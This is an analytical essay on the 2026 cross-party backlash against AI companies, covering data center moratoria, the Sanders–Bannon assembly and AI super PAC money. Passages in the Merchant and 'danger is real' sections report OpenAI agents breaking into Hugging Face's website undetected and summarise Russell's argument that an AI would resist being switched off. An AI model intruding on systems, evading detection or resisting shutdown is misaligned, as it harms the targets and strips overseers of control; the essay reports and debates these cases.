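After the regents' vote, township officials vowed to use every legal means to stop the center, Allnutt (2026) reported in *‘We don't want your community benefits’*. The quotation in the headline fits their response to the university, which had promised $5 million over five years for the surrounding area. The center is due to open in 2031, but Los Alamos has not committed any money. A laboratory spokesperson told Giella that the classified part was not in the future budget plans of the federal agency that oversees nuclear weapons. Federal officials could therefore do as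 much to stop that part as 17 working groups in Michigan.

### Whether working together changes minds

Messersmith-Glavin thinks that Trump voters have real grievances, including rising electricity bills and water shortages, but that some direct their anger at other working people, such as recent immigrants. A shared campaign gives the left a reason to talk to them. If those conversations go well, they may come to blame companies and the economic system instead. In John Judis's terms, this would turn right-wing populists into left-wing ones. Messersmith-Glavin calls this an opportunity but does not promise that it will work, and he gives no example of a Trump voter who changed their mind.

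Research on contact between groups gives him some support. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact reduces prejudice best when people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the approval of those in authority. A campaign against a data center gives people a shared goal, and it has official approval where local officials also oppose the project. But in Ypsilanti the two sides mostly work apart, so their members get less of the contact that might reduce their prejudice.

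An experiment in Iraq tested shared effort more directly. The political scientist Salma Mousa assigned Christian footballers displaced by Islamic State either to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. She reported in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) that players on mixed teams were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to train with Muslims six months later. The effect on their behaviour towards Muslim strangers was much weaker. If the same is true in Michigan, a Trump voter might grow fond of the trans activist who campaigns alongside him without changing his view of trans people in general. His view of immigrants might not change either, since he may not meet any in the campaign.

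Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied doorstep conversations, some of them about unauthorised immigrants. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports that canvassers who only made arguments had no effect, while those who also listened without judging and swapped personal stories with voters made them less hostile for at least four months. The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations. It would move a typical voter from the middle of the population to a position more welcoming than about 53 per cent of it, which could matter in a close election.

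These results suggest that Messersmith-Glavin's "hard discussions" about class and capitalism are the less promising method if they consist mainly of arguments. Kim's advice to look for the "kernel of truth" in each Trump voter's beliefs sounds closer to what worked. The canvassers also deliberately raised immigration, whereas neighbours at a meeting about water may never mention it. None of these studies was about data centers. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask residents about immigrants and AI companies before and after a campaign, then compare their answers with those from a similar town where no developer had applied to build.

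### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Of the two main trackers, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, while Relae's figures cover only cancellations.

| Quarter | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | about $130 billion |
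| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2025 | Relae | Cancelled | 7 | not given |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls the first quarter's total the largest on record, about equal to the total for all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on the political risks of these projects, so it has a commercial interest in making the risks look serious.

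The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. Despite that headline, the number of projects had fallen by 40 per cent since the first quarter, and their value by nearly half. The figures don't show steady growth, but a single quarter's fall proves little, because a few very large projects can change the total and some developers may have started to avoid hostile areas.

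Relae's count of cancelled data center projects rose. According to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and blocked four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae attributes all 16 cancellations to community pushback, but a developer may also withdraw because it lost a customer or couldn't secure enough electricity.

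The totals look smaller beside the number of data centers on the way. Messersmith-Glavin puts that at 3,000 or more, either planned or under construction. As a share of these, the 16 cancellations and the 75 projects blocked or delayed in the busiest quarter come to

16 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

75 ÷ 3,000 = 2.5 per cent

Several quarters at the higher rate would add up, and even a delay can be expensive. Still, most projects are going ahead. The counts also do not record who took part in each campaign, so a victory won entirely by Democrats in a Democratic suburb is treated the same as one that needed both parties.

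### State and local moratoria

Maine nearly became the first state to halt large data centers. Both chambers of its legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

New York was first instead. Its lawmakers passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June, covering state permits for data centers with a peak demand above 20 megawatts, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. It pauses environmental permits for up to a year while the state writes new rules, but only for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order therefore leaves out some mid-sized projects that the legislature wanted to pause.

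Texas, under a Republican governor, halted new data center connections to the electricity grid until an audit was complete. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods' advice to developers. Mills and Hochul are both Democrats, so a governor's party is a poor guide to their policy on data centers.

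Local governments have moved faster than states. By early August most states had at least one city or county that had acted to pause construction, as Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported. Some did so before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists several examples:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months on 30 June.
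- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on 3 August, after developers had approached neighbouring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium on 10 August that runs through 2031, because it was worried about its water supply.

Santa Fe County votes heavily for Democrats and Independence County heavily for Republicans, so opposition exists on both sides. These moratoria are better evidence that left and right want the same thing than that they are working together, because officials can pass similar rules without speaking to one another. The moratoria were also fairly easy to pass, since nobody had yet been promised jobs or tax revenue from a particular project.

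### What the campaigns should aim for

Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* argues that mainstream politicians will not lead this movement because both parties take money from Big Tech, and that socialists can because they do not depend on those donors. The article begins in Tucson, Arizona, where the local Democratic Socialists of America joined a campaign against a huge data center called Project Blue. A thousand people came to a public meeting in the summer of 2025, and in August the city council voted unanimously not to annex the land, which meant the city would not supply the water. "We really thought we had won," one of the group's leaders said. But by May 2026 opponents were demonstrating near the construction site.

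Socialists can evidently help organise a large local campaign, even if it doesn't always fully succeed. Whether they should lead one is less clear. In Tucson, water is scarce and people of every party use it, so a campaigner did not need to be a socialist to make the argument. In a place like Howell Township, socialist leadership might drive away the conservatives who make the opposition effective. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, the writer Astra Taylor instead described the issue as a huge opportunity for the Democratic Party, one of the two parties that Jacobin's article presents as compromised.

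*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* treats a moratorium as leverage. Under its plan, campaigners would stop construction until the public gained real control over AI. But leverage is useful only to people willing to trade it for something. Jacobin's socialists might let construction resume if the public owned the data centers. Faiz Shakir, who managed Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, told Flanders that towns could use their resistance to demand better deals, including affordable housing and no rise in electricity rates. A farmer who wants no data center beside his fields would regard either bargain as a defeat, so the coalition is likely to be strongest before a developer makes a good offer.

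Unions are already divided over data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides, because construction unions want the work. In June the AFL-CIO's convention declared that "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labour. Stephen Lerner, a veteran organiser, thinks this is a mistake. He argues in *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (In These Times) that unions grow when they join broad movements, and that a construction boom will do little for a trade in which only 11 per cent of workers are unionised. He may be right about the long term, but an electrician may reasonably prefer the job on offer this year. So a local campaign against data centers can gain Trump voters but lose union members who would normally side with the left.

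Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders published *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* in July. They accept that residents have good reasons to object to data centers, but worry that focusing on the buildings distracts from the growing power of the companies behind them. Those companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, from software to medicine, and can withstand losing some of their sites. The two writers would rather see campaigners fight for state regulation, a tax on AI computation, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems under public control.

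They think local campaigns work best against early, speculative proposals that might have failed anyway. In Saline Township, also in Washtenaw County, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build. Howell Township fits the pattern less well, because a trustee there said that Meta, which has plenty of money, was behind the proposal. But that project was also at an early stage.

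Schneier and Sanders are less convincing when they suggest that AI companies may be "banking on" people to fight data centers instead of the companies' wider power. They offer no evidence of such a plan, and a company would surely prefer no opposition at all. They also write that demand for large data centers may fall as AI models become small enough to run on phones and laptops. That is possible, but by their own figure US companies are spending three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centers in 2026, so the companies are betting heavily that demand won't fall.

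Some organisers would reply that people start with data centers and go on to wider concerns about AI. Miles Kampf-Lassin's *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy*, published in In These Times in August, presents the fight over construction as part of a larger effort to make AI serve the public. He wants much the same thing as Schneier and Sanders, and disagrees with them mainly about whether a campaign over water and noise will lead people to support it. The Annenberg surveys suggest that it had not done so by the summer of 2026, since opposition to data centers had grown but wider doubts about AI had not. But people who have spent a year going to meetings in Ypsilanti may have changed their views much more than the country as a whole.

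## Whether critics of the AI industry should work with Bannon or with people who warn of extinction

A campaigner in Ypsilanti risks very little by working with a neighbour who voted for Trump. Sanders took a bigger risk by appearing beside Bannon, who has a national audience and ambitions well beyond AI, and some people on the left thought he should not have done it. Other critics of the AI industry had doubts about the researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone. The two disputes overlap because people who think the danger is greater will accept worse partners.

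### Kishore's case against sharing a platform

The harshest attack from the left came from Joseph Kishore, who won a few thousand votes as the Socialist Equality Party's presidential candidate in 2024. The party is Trotskyist and wants workers to organise independently of parties that accept capitalism. Kishore had already attacked Sanders over AI in August, so his opposition to Sanders did not depend on Bannon. The day after the assembly, he argued in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) that the shared platform made Bannon respectable, hid how far Bannon's aims differ from the left's, and diverted workers' anger. People who reject the rest of Kishore's politics may still share this worry.

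Kishore says that Sanders, Weingarten and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, were "politically legitimizing the fascist right". He points out that Sanders and Bannon spoke back to back, live on the television channel C-SPAN, and that Tegmark introduced them in nearly identical language. The similar introductions do suggest that the two men have equal standing. But Bannon had already worked in the White House and had little respectability to gain on the right. He could gain it only among union members and Sanders's supporters, who trust the people he appeared with. A pollster could test whether he did by asking Democrats about him before and after such an event. Bannon also praised Sanders's summary of the risk, which became the best-known compliment of the day and may have helped Sanders with *War Room* listeners.

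The claim about hidden aims is stronger. Kishore quotes Marsha Blackburn, another speaker, pledging to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". Immigration is hard to separate from AI, though a defender of the assembly might call it a separate subject. Spitfire News reports that the data company Palantir sells AI surveillance technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. A left-wing critic of surveillance wants those sales to stop, while a supporter of mass deportation has a reason to want more. Both could sign a principle about human liberty and still disagree about one of the main ways the government uses AI on people.

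They also disagree about democracy, including whether a president has to leave office. In October 2025 Bannon told *The Economist* that there was a plan for Trump to serve a third term, although the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. He has endorsed a declaration against concentrated power, but he wants the president to decide which AI models companies may release. At the assembly he acknowledged only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of Trump, Shepard and Birnbaum reported.

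Kishore says the anger was diverted in order "to disorient and demobilize" opposition to Trump. A list of speakers cannot show what anyone intended, though the event could have had that effect even if nobody intended it. Workers who came to hear about billionaires taking their jobs also heard Bannon blame the Chinese Communist Party, which is how right-wing populism works in John Judis's account. But in his next article Kishore described the whole bloc as united in "hostility to China", which is wrong about Sanders. Sanders called for a treaty with Beijing from the same stage, and The Daily Wire, a conservative site, had accused him of partnering with China.

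Kishore's factual claims vary in accuracy. He is right that Amy Kremer, who spoke at the assembly and leads a campaign called Humans First, organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* identifies her that way in its headline. But Kishore calls her a "coup conspirator", and no prosecutor has charged her with that. He also credits the assembly with launching the 20 October walkout, which was Irreplaceable's project.

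Kishore's most damaging claim is that in 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish news site. The offer was real, and the Swedish magazine *Expo* revealed it. Tegmark said the institute withdrew it after learning more about the site and before the press took an interest. The episode reflects badly on how the institute checked its grants, but it is weak evidence for Kishore's later statement that the institute "has relations with the far-right".

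He made that statement on 24 September in the World Socialist Web Site's *Silence of the lambs* (2026), which accuses the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the country's largest socialist organisation, of covering up Sanders's appearance with Bannon. According to Kishore, neither the DSA nor the publications around it had mentioned the event. His evidence is mostly about *Jacobin*, which published three articles on AI that week but none on the assembly. One of them used a photograph of Sanders speaking there without the original caption, which named Bannon. The charge also fits *In These Times*, which printed Sanders's speech with an introduction that left Bannon out.

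However, the magazines made these choices, and neither magazine belongs to the DSA. Sanders isn't a member either, so the DSA had no particular duty to explain his actions. Its silence could mean approval, embarrassment or a lack of interest. Readers of both magazines still deserved an argument about whether the left should appear with Bannon, and Kishore was one of the few writers on the left to offer one.

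### The case for working with opponents

The organisers and union leaders had given their reasons six months earlier, in an article by Tina Nguyen of The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies excerpted. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have campaigned for child safety alone, but that it could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. They would be nervous, she said, if it joined other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the other side of the aisle. Her account of how pressure works in Congress is sensible, because a Republican can ignore a teachers' union that will support his opponent whatever he does, but he can't so easily ignore his own church or the hosts his voters listen to.

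Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, gave a bolder justification. At the New Orleans meeting, she kept hearing guests say that they would "not have the luxury" of debating other issues unless they got AI right. If AI might kill everyone or end self-government, this is very hard to rebut, because people could lose the ability to decide immigration policy or anything else. But the argument is much weaker if the main dangers are lost jobs and surveillance, since people could then reasonably decide that a third term for Trump, or mass deportation, would be worse than anything the AI companies were likely to do.

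The guests in New Orleans agreed on a lot. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who attended, was surprised by how quickly they settled questions about autonomous weapons and chatbots that exploit children's attachment to them. Even the least popular principle had 94 per cent approval. But the institute had chosen the guests and deliberately invited nobody from the industry, because Javorsky had seen corporate interests take over similar events. In 2017 it had invited people from the industry, and Altman and Musk endorsed its principles for AI research. The 94 per cent therefore measures agreement among people who already opposed the companies.

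Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the broader coalition but said that while "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," deciding what they do want is harder.

Trotsky himself accepted alliances with opponents. In 1931 he urged German communists to fight the Nazis alongside the Social Democrats, whom they hated, and wrote that one could make such an agreement even with the devil and his grandmother. His condition was that the communists remain free to criticise their partners. Sanders seems to have kept that freedom, since he criticised Trump minutes before Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke. Kishore could fairly answer that Trotsky wanted workers' parties to ally against fascists, and that Kishore regards Bannon as a fascist.

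A more practical objection is that left and right had already defeated preemption twice while campaigning separately, so defenders of a shared stage have to explain what it adds. It clearly adds publicity, and face-to-face meetings produced a common text that separate campaigns probably would not have. But when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, it still had no Republican sponsor.

### Objections on the right to Bannon's partners

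Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen in March that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from either left or right, but it came from both. Some conservatives accused Bannon of lending his name to the enemy, much as Kishore accused Sanders.

Most of their attacks concerned Humans First, which campaigns mainly on the right and organised the letter to Trump that Bannon signed in May. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a "censorship vehicle" built by the effective altruist left. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort, and its donors fund a large share of AI safety research. In The Dossier's account, effective altruists knew that a progressive could not win support for AI regulation while Trump was president, so they recruited a *War Room* correspondent as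 a co-founder and obtained signatures from Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also found that effective altruists were involved in the group's origins, and reported that some Trump allies suspected "astroturf", a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind apparently ordinary citizens. These accounts also cast doubt on Kishore's claim that Humans First grew out of Kremer's earlier organisation, the one behind the January 6 rally.

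David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as Trump's AI adviser, made the broadest version of the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that he said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn.

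A *War Room* listener may want to know about the donors who fund advocacy groups, but their money doesn't show that the public's distrust is artificial. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If donors who fear extinction had manufactured the distrust, people would probably have picked up that fear first. Seismic also had good reason to hope for a different result.

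Sacks has a better argument about remedies. The Daily Wire reports that he thinks the future is more likely to resemble George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than *The Terminator*, because people who worry about AI safety always want more central government control. Bannon's proposal that the president approve powerful models fits that description, so a conservative can object to it regardless of who funds Humans First.

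The group's meetings were small but politically mixed. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 New Yorkers attended one, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists.

### Merchant on the uses of fear

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, is on the left of this debate and wants a mass movement against Big Tech. In the week of Coxon's resignation, people who rarely discussed AI kept asking him whether it would kill them. Merchant (2026) answered no in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, published three days before the assembly. But he thought the companies' actual conduct was bad enough, and that the idea of extinction "may help fuel the movement" against them.

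He argues that AI will not exterminate humanity, because AI systems have done harm only where people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". His examples are break-ins at other companies, automatically generated lists of people to kill, and software sold to replace workers. In each case, he wants the public to blame the companies and the people who run them.

The OpenAI agents that broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, worked together undetected. However, OpenAI can be fully responsible for that without having directed it, just as a railway is responsible for a runaway train. Merchant comes close to admitting this when he writes that companies "allowed" their systems to carry out such break-ins. Since a company can lose control of its agents for a time, it is reasonable to ask what would happen with more capable ones, and Merchant does not answer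 that by arguing about blame.

Merchant also accuses the industry of "doom marketing", in which a company advertises its product's power to investors, customers and governments by saying the product could end the world. Sam Altman helped popularize the idea of superhuman AI by calling it a danger to humanity, and his company became one of the most valuable in the world. Merchant thinks journalists were wary of earlier warnings because they were somewhat aware of this tactic.

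The accusation fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his job, or the scientists outside the companies. Reuters reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible, signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence alongside Bannon and Beck. Hinton had left Google two years earlier to speak freely. A warning that leads to a bill with 20-year prison sentences is also a risky way to advertise. And a statement can be both good publicity and true, so the motive for making it is weak evidence about the risk.

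Merchant's explanation of why the alarm finally spread is more persuasive. When executives talked about extinction in 2023, people could dismiss them as eccentrics. By 2026 their companies were far richer, the public had seen more of their behaviour and of AI's effects, data centers had made the downsides visible, and news outlets had steadily reported on systems going wrong. In Merchant's account, people were ready to believe the worst about AI because they already distrusted its makers. This is consistent with Nathaniel Persily's view that the distrust comes from experience.

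Kishore, by contrast, sees no use in the fear. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders’ AI letter* (2026) calls a letter the senator wrote that summer "calculated to stoke fear", and says it hid the decisive fact that a financial oligarchy owns AI. The charge of concealment is hard to reconcile with Sanders's complaint at the assembly that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the decisions about AI. One can still doubt whether he would take enough away from them.

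### The case that the danger is real

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, explains the central step of the researchers' argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee. A clever enough robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The same applies to almost any goal, so the argument does not require AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. The researchers add that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that the companies have no reliable way to give those systems the right goals or check that the systems have them, and that people might be unable to correct a sufficiently capable system afterwards.

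The evidence for these steps is uneven. According to Shepard and Birnbaum, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was becoming better at improving itself, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without detection. Both support the claim that companies can't always check what their systems are doing, but they don't show that a system could defeat all of humanity, which would take far more than breaking into a website. Merchant reports that people in the industry commonly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, but these are personal judgements, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the chance. Even so, a 1 per cent chance would be far more than any government accepts from a nuclear reactor, so someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is much too high could still want strict rules.

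Sanders gave a conditional warning at the assembly, saying that "if AI surpasses human intelligence", it would escape human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The subtitle of his *Wall Street Journal* article listed jobs, equality, connection and democracy among AI's victims, "and maybe the human race". He treats extinction as one harm among several, which makes it easier for someone like Merchant to work with him.

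Other members of the alliance have made similar compromises. Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, but found some overlap between the doomers' concerns and his own. The Future of Life Institute, which has warned about dangers to humanity for more than a decade, also compromised. None of the declaration's five headings mentions extinction, and in AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) Tegmark spoke of AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". The institute also had the declaration's principles tested on voters. The most popular, which combined keeping humans in charge with protecting children and families, had 80 per cent support, and even the least popular, on monopoly, had 69 per cent.

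Fear of extinction may not unite voters on the left and right as these leaders hope. YouGov found that this fear had grown a great deal among liberals since 2023 but not at all among conservatives, so a campaign built on it might recruit many more people on Sanders's side than on Bannon's. After Sanders's data center announcement in March, Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

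The two fears also lead to different demands. If extinction is the main worry, a company could satisfy its critics by delaying its most advanced models while still selling software that replaces workers. If jobs and ownership are the main worry, the public could take half the shares and let the research continue. Merchant's movement can use the alarm about extinction while it wants the companies to slow down, but it would need to make its other demands early, before a slowdown persuaded people who fear extinction that the problem had gone away.

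### The campaign against NAFTA

A similar mix of people from the left and right campaigned against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993, when President Clinton asked Congress to approve it. The agreement removed most barriers to trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Unions, Ralph Nader and Jesse Jackson opposed it from the left. Pat Buchanan, a nationalist who had challenged the first President Bush for the Republican nomination, opposed it from the right, and so did Ross Perot, a billionaire who had run for president as an independent. Sanders, then the only independent in the House, voted against it.

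The House approved the agreement on 17 November 1993 by 234 votes to 200. A tie would have defeated it, so opponents needed to change 17 votes:

234 − 17 = 217 and 200 + 17 = 217

Democrats cast 156 of the votes against and Republicans only 43. Buchanan's side of the coalition therefore failed to win over enough Republicans, and Bannon's side has the same weakness.

Each side still gained something. Clinton had added side agreements on labour and the environment to win over Democrats, though unions thought them too weak. In 1998 the House voted down his request for authority to negotiate further deals that Congress could not amend, again with opposition from both left and right. The larger gain came a generation later, when Trump, who had called NAFTA the worst trade deal ever, replaced it with an agreement that took effect in 2020. House Democrats had bargained for stronger enforcement of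 workers' rights in Mexico, and the AFL-CIO supported the result, though Sanders voted against it, as he had against NAFTA.

Working for the same result did not bring the partners closer on immigration. Buchanan ran for president again in 1996 and called for a five-year halt to most legal immigration. The AFL-CIO moved the other way and in 2000 called for an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The unions had fought the same agreement as Buchanan without adopting his views, which offers Weingarten and Shuler some reassurance. But the episode gives Messersmith-Glavin less reason to hope that a common campaign will change the right.

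Kishore's fear about where workers' anger goes finds more support in how people voted after NAFTA. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), by Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright, compares counties and finds that those whose industries were most vulnerable to the agreement suffered large and lasting job losses. These counties had historically voted Democratic, but they turned away from the party in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 most of their votes in House elections went to Republicans. Among opponents of free trade, the shift was larger for social conservatives. Yet House Republicans had backed NAFTA by 132 to 43, while most House Democrats had opposed it.

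Unions that took the same side as Buchanan should not be blamed for this. They campaigned mostly apart from him, and the voters appear to have been punishing Clinton, who had pushed the agreement through Congress. Democrats were in danger because their own president had sided with business, which left the right free to win over angry voters. On that reading, Sanders would harm his cause more by leaving the subject of AI to Bannon than by sharing a programme with him.

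NAFTA is also a partial test of alarming predictions. Perot and the economist Pat Choate warned that 5.9 million American jobs were at risk. Vice President Al Gore debated Perot on television eight days before the vote and portrayed him as a scaremonger, and support for the agreement rose. The Congressional Research Service later judged that NAFTA had caused neither the huge job losses its critics feared nor the large gains its supporters promised. But job losses were severe in the most exposed counties, and Perot's national figure had made them easier to ignore.

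Warnings about AI carry a similar risk, especially when they come with a date. Coxon said that many people at the two companies saw a decent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade. If 2030 arrives without one, the companies' defenders will say what Gore said about Perot, even though the danger may still be real. Campaigners who rely on the break-in at Hugging Face, or on people who have already lost their jobs, avoid this risk.

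## Politicians' ties to AI companies and the November 2026 elections

At the Pro-Human Assembly, Casar attacked Leading the Future, the largest political fund backed by AI investors and executives. Sanders called on the heads of AI companies to stop giving money to such funds, The New Republic reported. Both men assumed that the money helps the industry get its way, but by November many commentators believed that voters had become so angry about AI that the industry's money harmed the politicians it supported.

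AI money could harm politicians in two ways. Opponents can attack them over it, which is easy to confirm from the advertisements. It might also make a candidate lose the election, but that is much harder to establish in a year when one party lost almost everywhere.

### The choice facing Democrats

Two September columns in Common Dreams urged the left to take on the industry's money. On 21 September, Reich challenged Democrats to choose economic populism over big money. A week later, *Wanted* (2026) called for an organised movement against the "AI oligarchs" and cited earlier American campaigns against powerful corporations as grounds for hope. Such a movement could pressure party leaders who would prefer to keep their donors.

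Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, reported on 10 September that Democratic strategists thought the backlash against Big Tech was ideal for their party, but that its leaders had done little with it except on data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, made the same complaint about both parties. Faiz Shakir, the Sanders adviser, offered an explanation in the spring. He told The New Republic that the industry had let every politician know "they're coming after you", and that the money it was putting into Democratic primaries was "out of control".

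Some Democrats also thought that attacking the industry was bad politics. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes a report on the "techlash trap" by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition aligned with the technology industry. Vorland argues that such attacks drove working-class voters and young men away from the party. His best evidence is a November 2025 poll by David Shor, in which seven of the largest technology companies averaged +34 in net favourability (the share of people who like something minus the share who dislike it), while "Big Tech" scored −2. People evidently like many of the companies they buy from but dislike the industry as a political force. That is a good reason not to attack Apple by name, but a weaker reason to accept help from a super PAC, which represents the industry as a political force. The poll also predates most of 2026, when opinion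 of AI worsened.

### How a super PAC works

An individual may give a candidate for Congress no more than $3,500 per election, and a company may give nothing directly. Super PACs provide a way round both limits. Since two court decisions in 2010, one of them the Supreme Court's *Citizens United*, they have been free to take any sum from a person, company or union. They can spend it on advertisements for or against candidates, provided they give the candidates no money and do not coordinate with them. Someone who gives $25 million to a super PAC is spending as much as about 7,100 people who each give a candidate the maximum:

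25,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 7,143

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But a political nonprofit usually doesn't have to name its donors, so a person who wants to stay anonymous can give to the nonprofit, which can then give to the super PAC.

Some politicians have ties to the AI industry that they never asked for, because a candidate can return a donation from an AI executive but has no way to withdraw an advertisement that a super PAC has already broadcast.

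### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large reserve, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It works through a separate committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

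The network's largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. These figures come from FEC filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network was said to have about $100 million at its launch, but the Brockmans paid only half of the $50 million they had promised.

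Much of what it raised did not go on reported advertising for or against candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, uses FEC reports to put such spending by Leading the Future and its allies at $27.9 million. The network finished the elections with just over $20 million. If it received only the $75 million from its three largest sources, the remainder is

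75 − 27.9 − 20 ≈ 27 million dollars

Staff, consultants, polling and issue advertising could account for that. This is hard to check because the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that sending the money this way broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

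Other groups supported the industry. Alliance for a Better Future spent mainly on Republicans. ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported on another, Innovation Council Action, which had ties to two of Trump's advisers.

### Who pays for the other side

By Gage's figures, the groups that favour regulation spent more on advertising than the industry's allies, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. A large share of the pro-regulation groups' money also came from the AI industry.

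The biggest of these groups is Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. It too has a committee for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its own gift on elections. The gift could still affect them, because the nonprofit can spend it on research and advertising about AI policy and leave election costs to other donors. An advertisement that praises a senator's AI bill in October may help the senator without mentioning the vote.

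Anthropic says it wants stronger safeguards, and people who left the company over safety have asked for them too. Anthropic may also have a commercial interest in them, because a large company can afford compulsory safety tests more easily than a new competitor can. Jasmine Sun found that many AI populists don't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. Those populists would have to count Public First's money as AI money too.

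Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are closer to AI populism. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers and from two educators' unions, including Weingarten's American Federation of Teachers. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups mostly attack candidates they consider too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic", a change that commentators say they have observed.

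### Alex Bores and the New York primary

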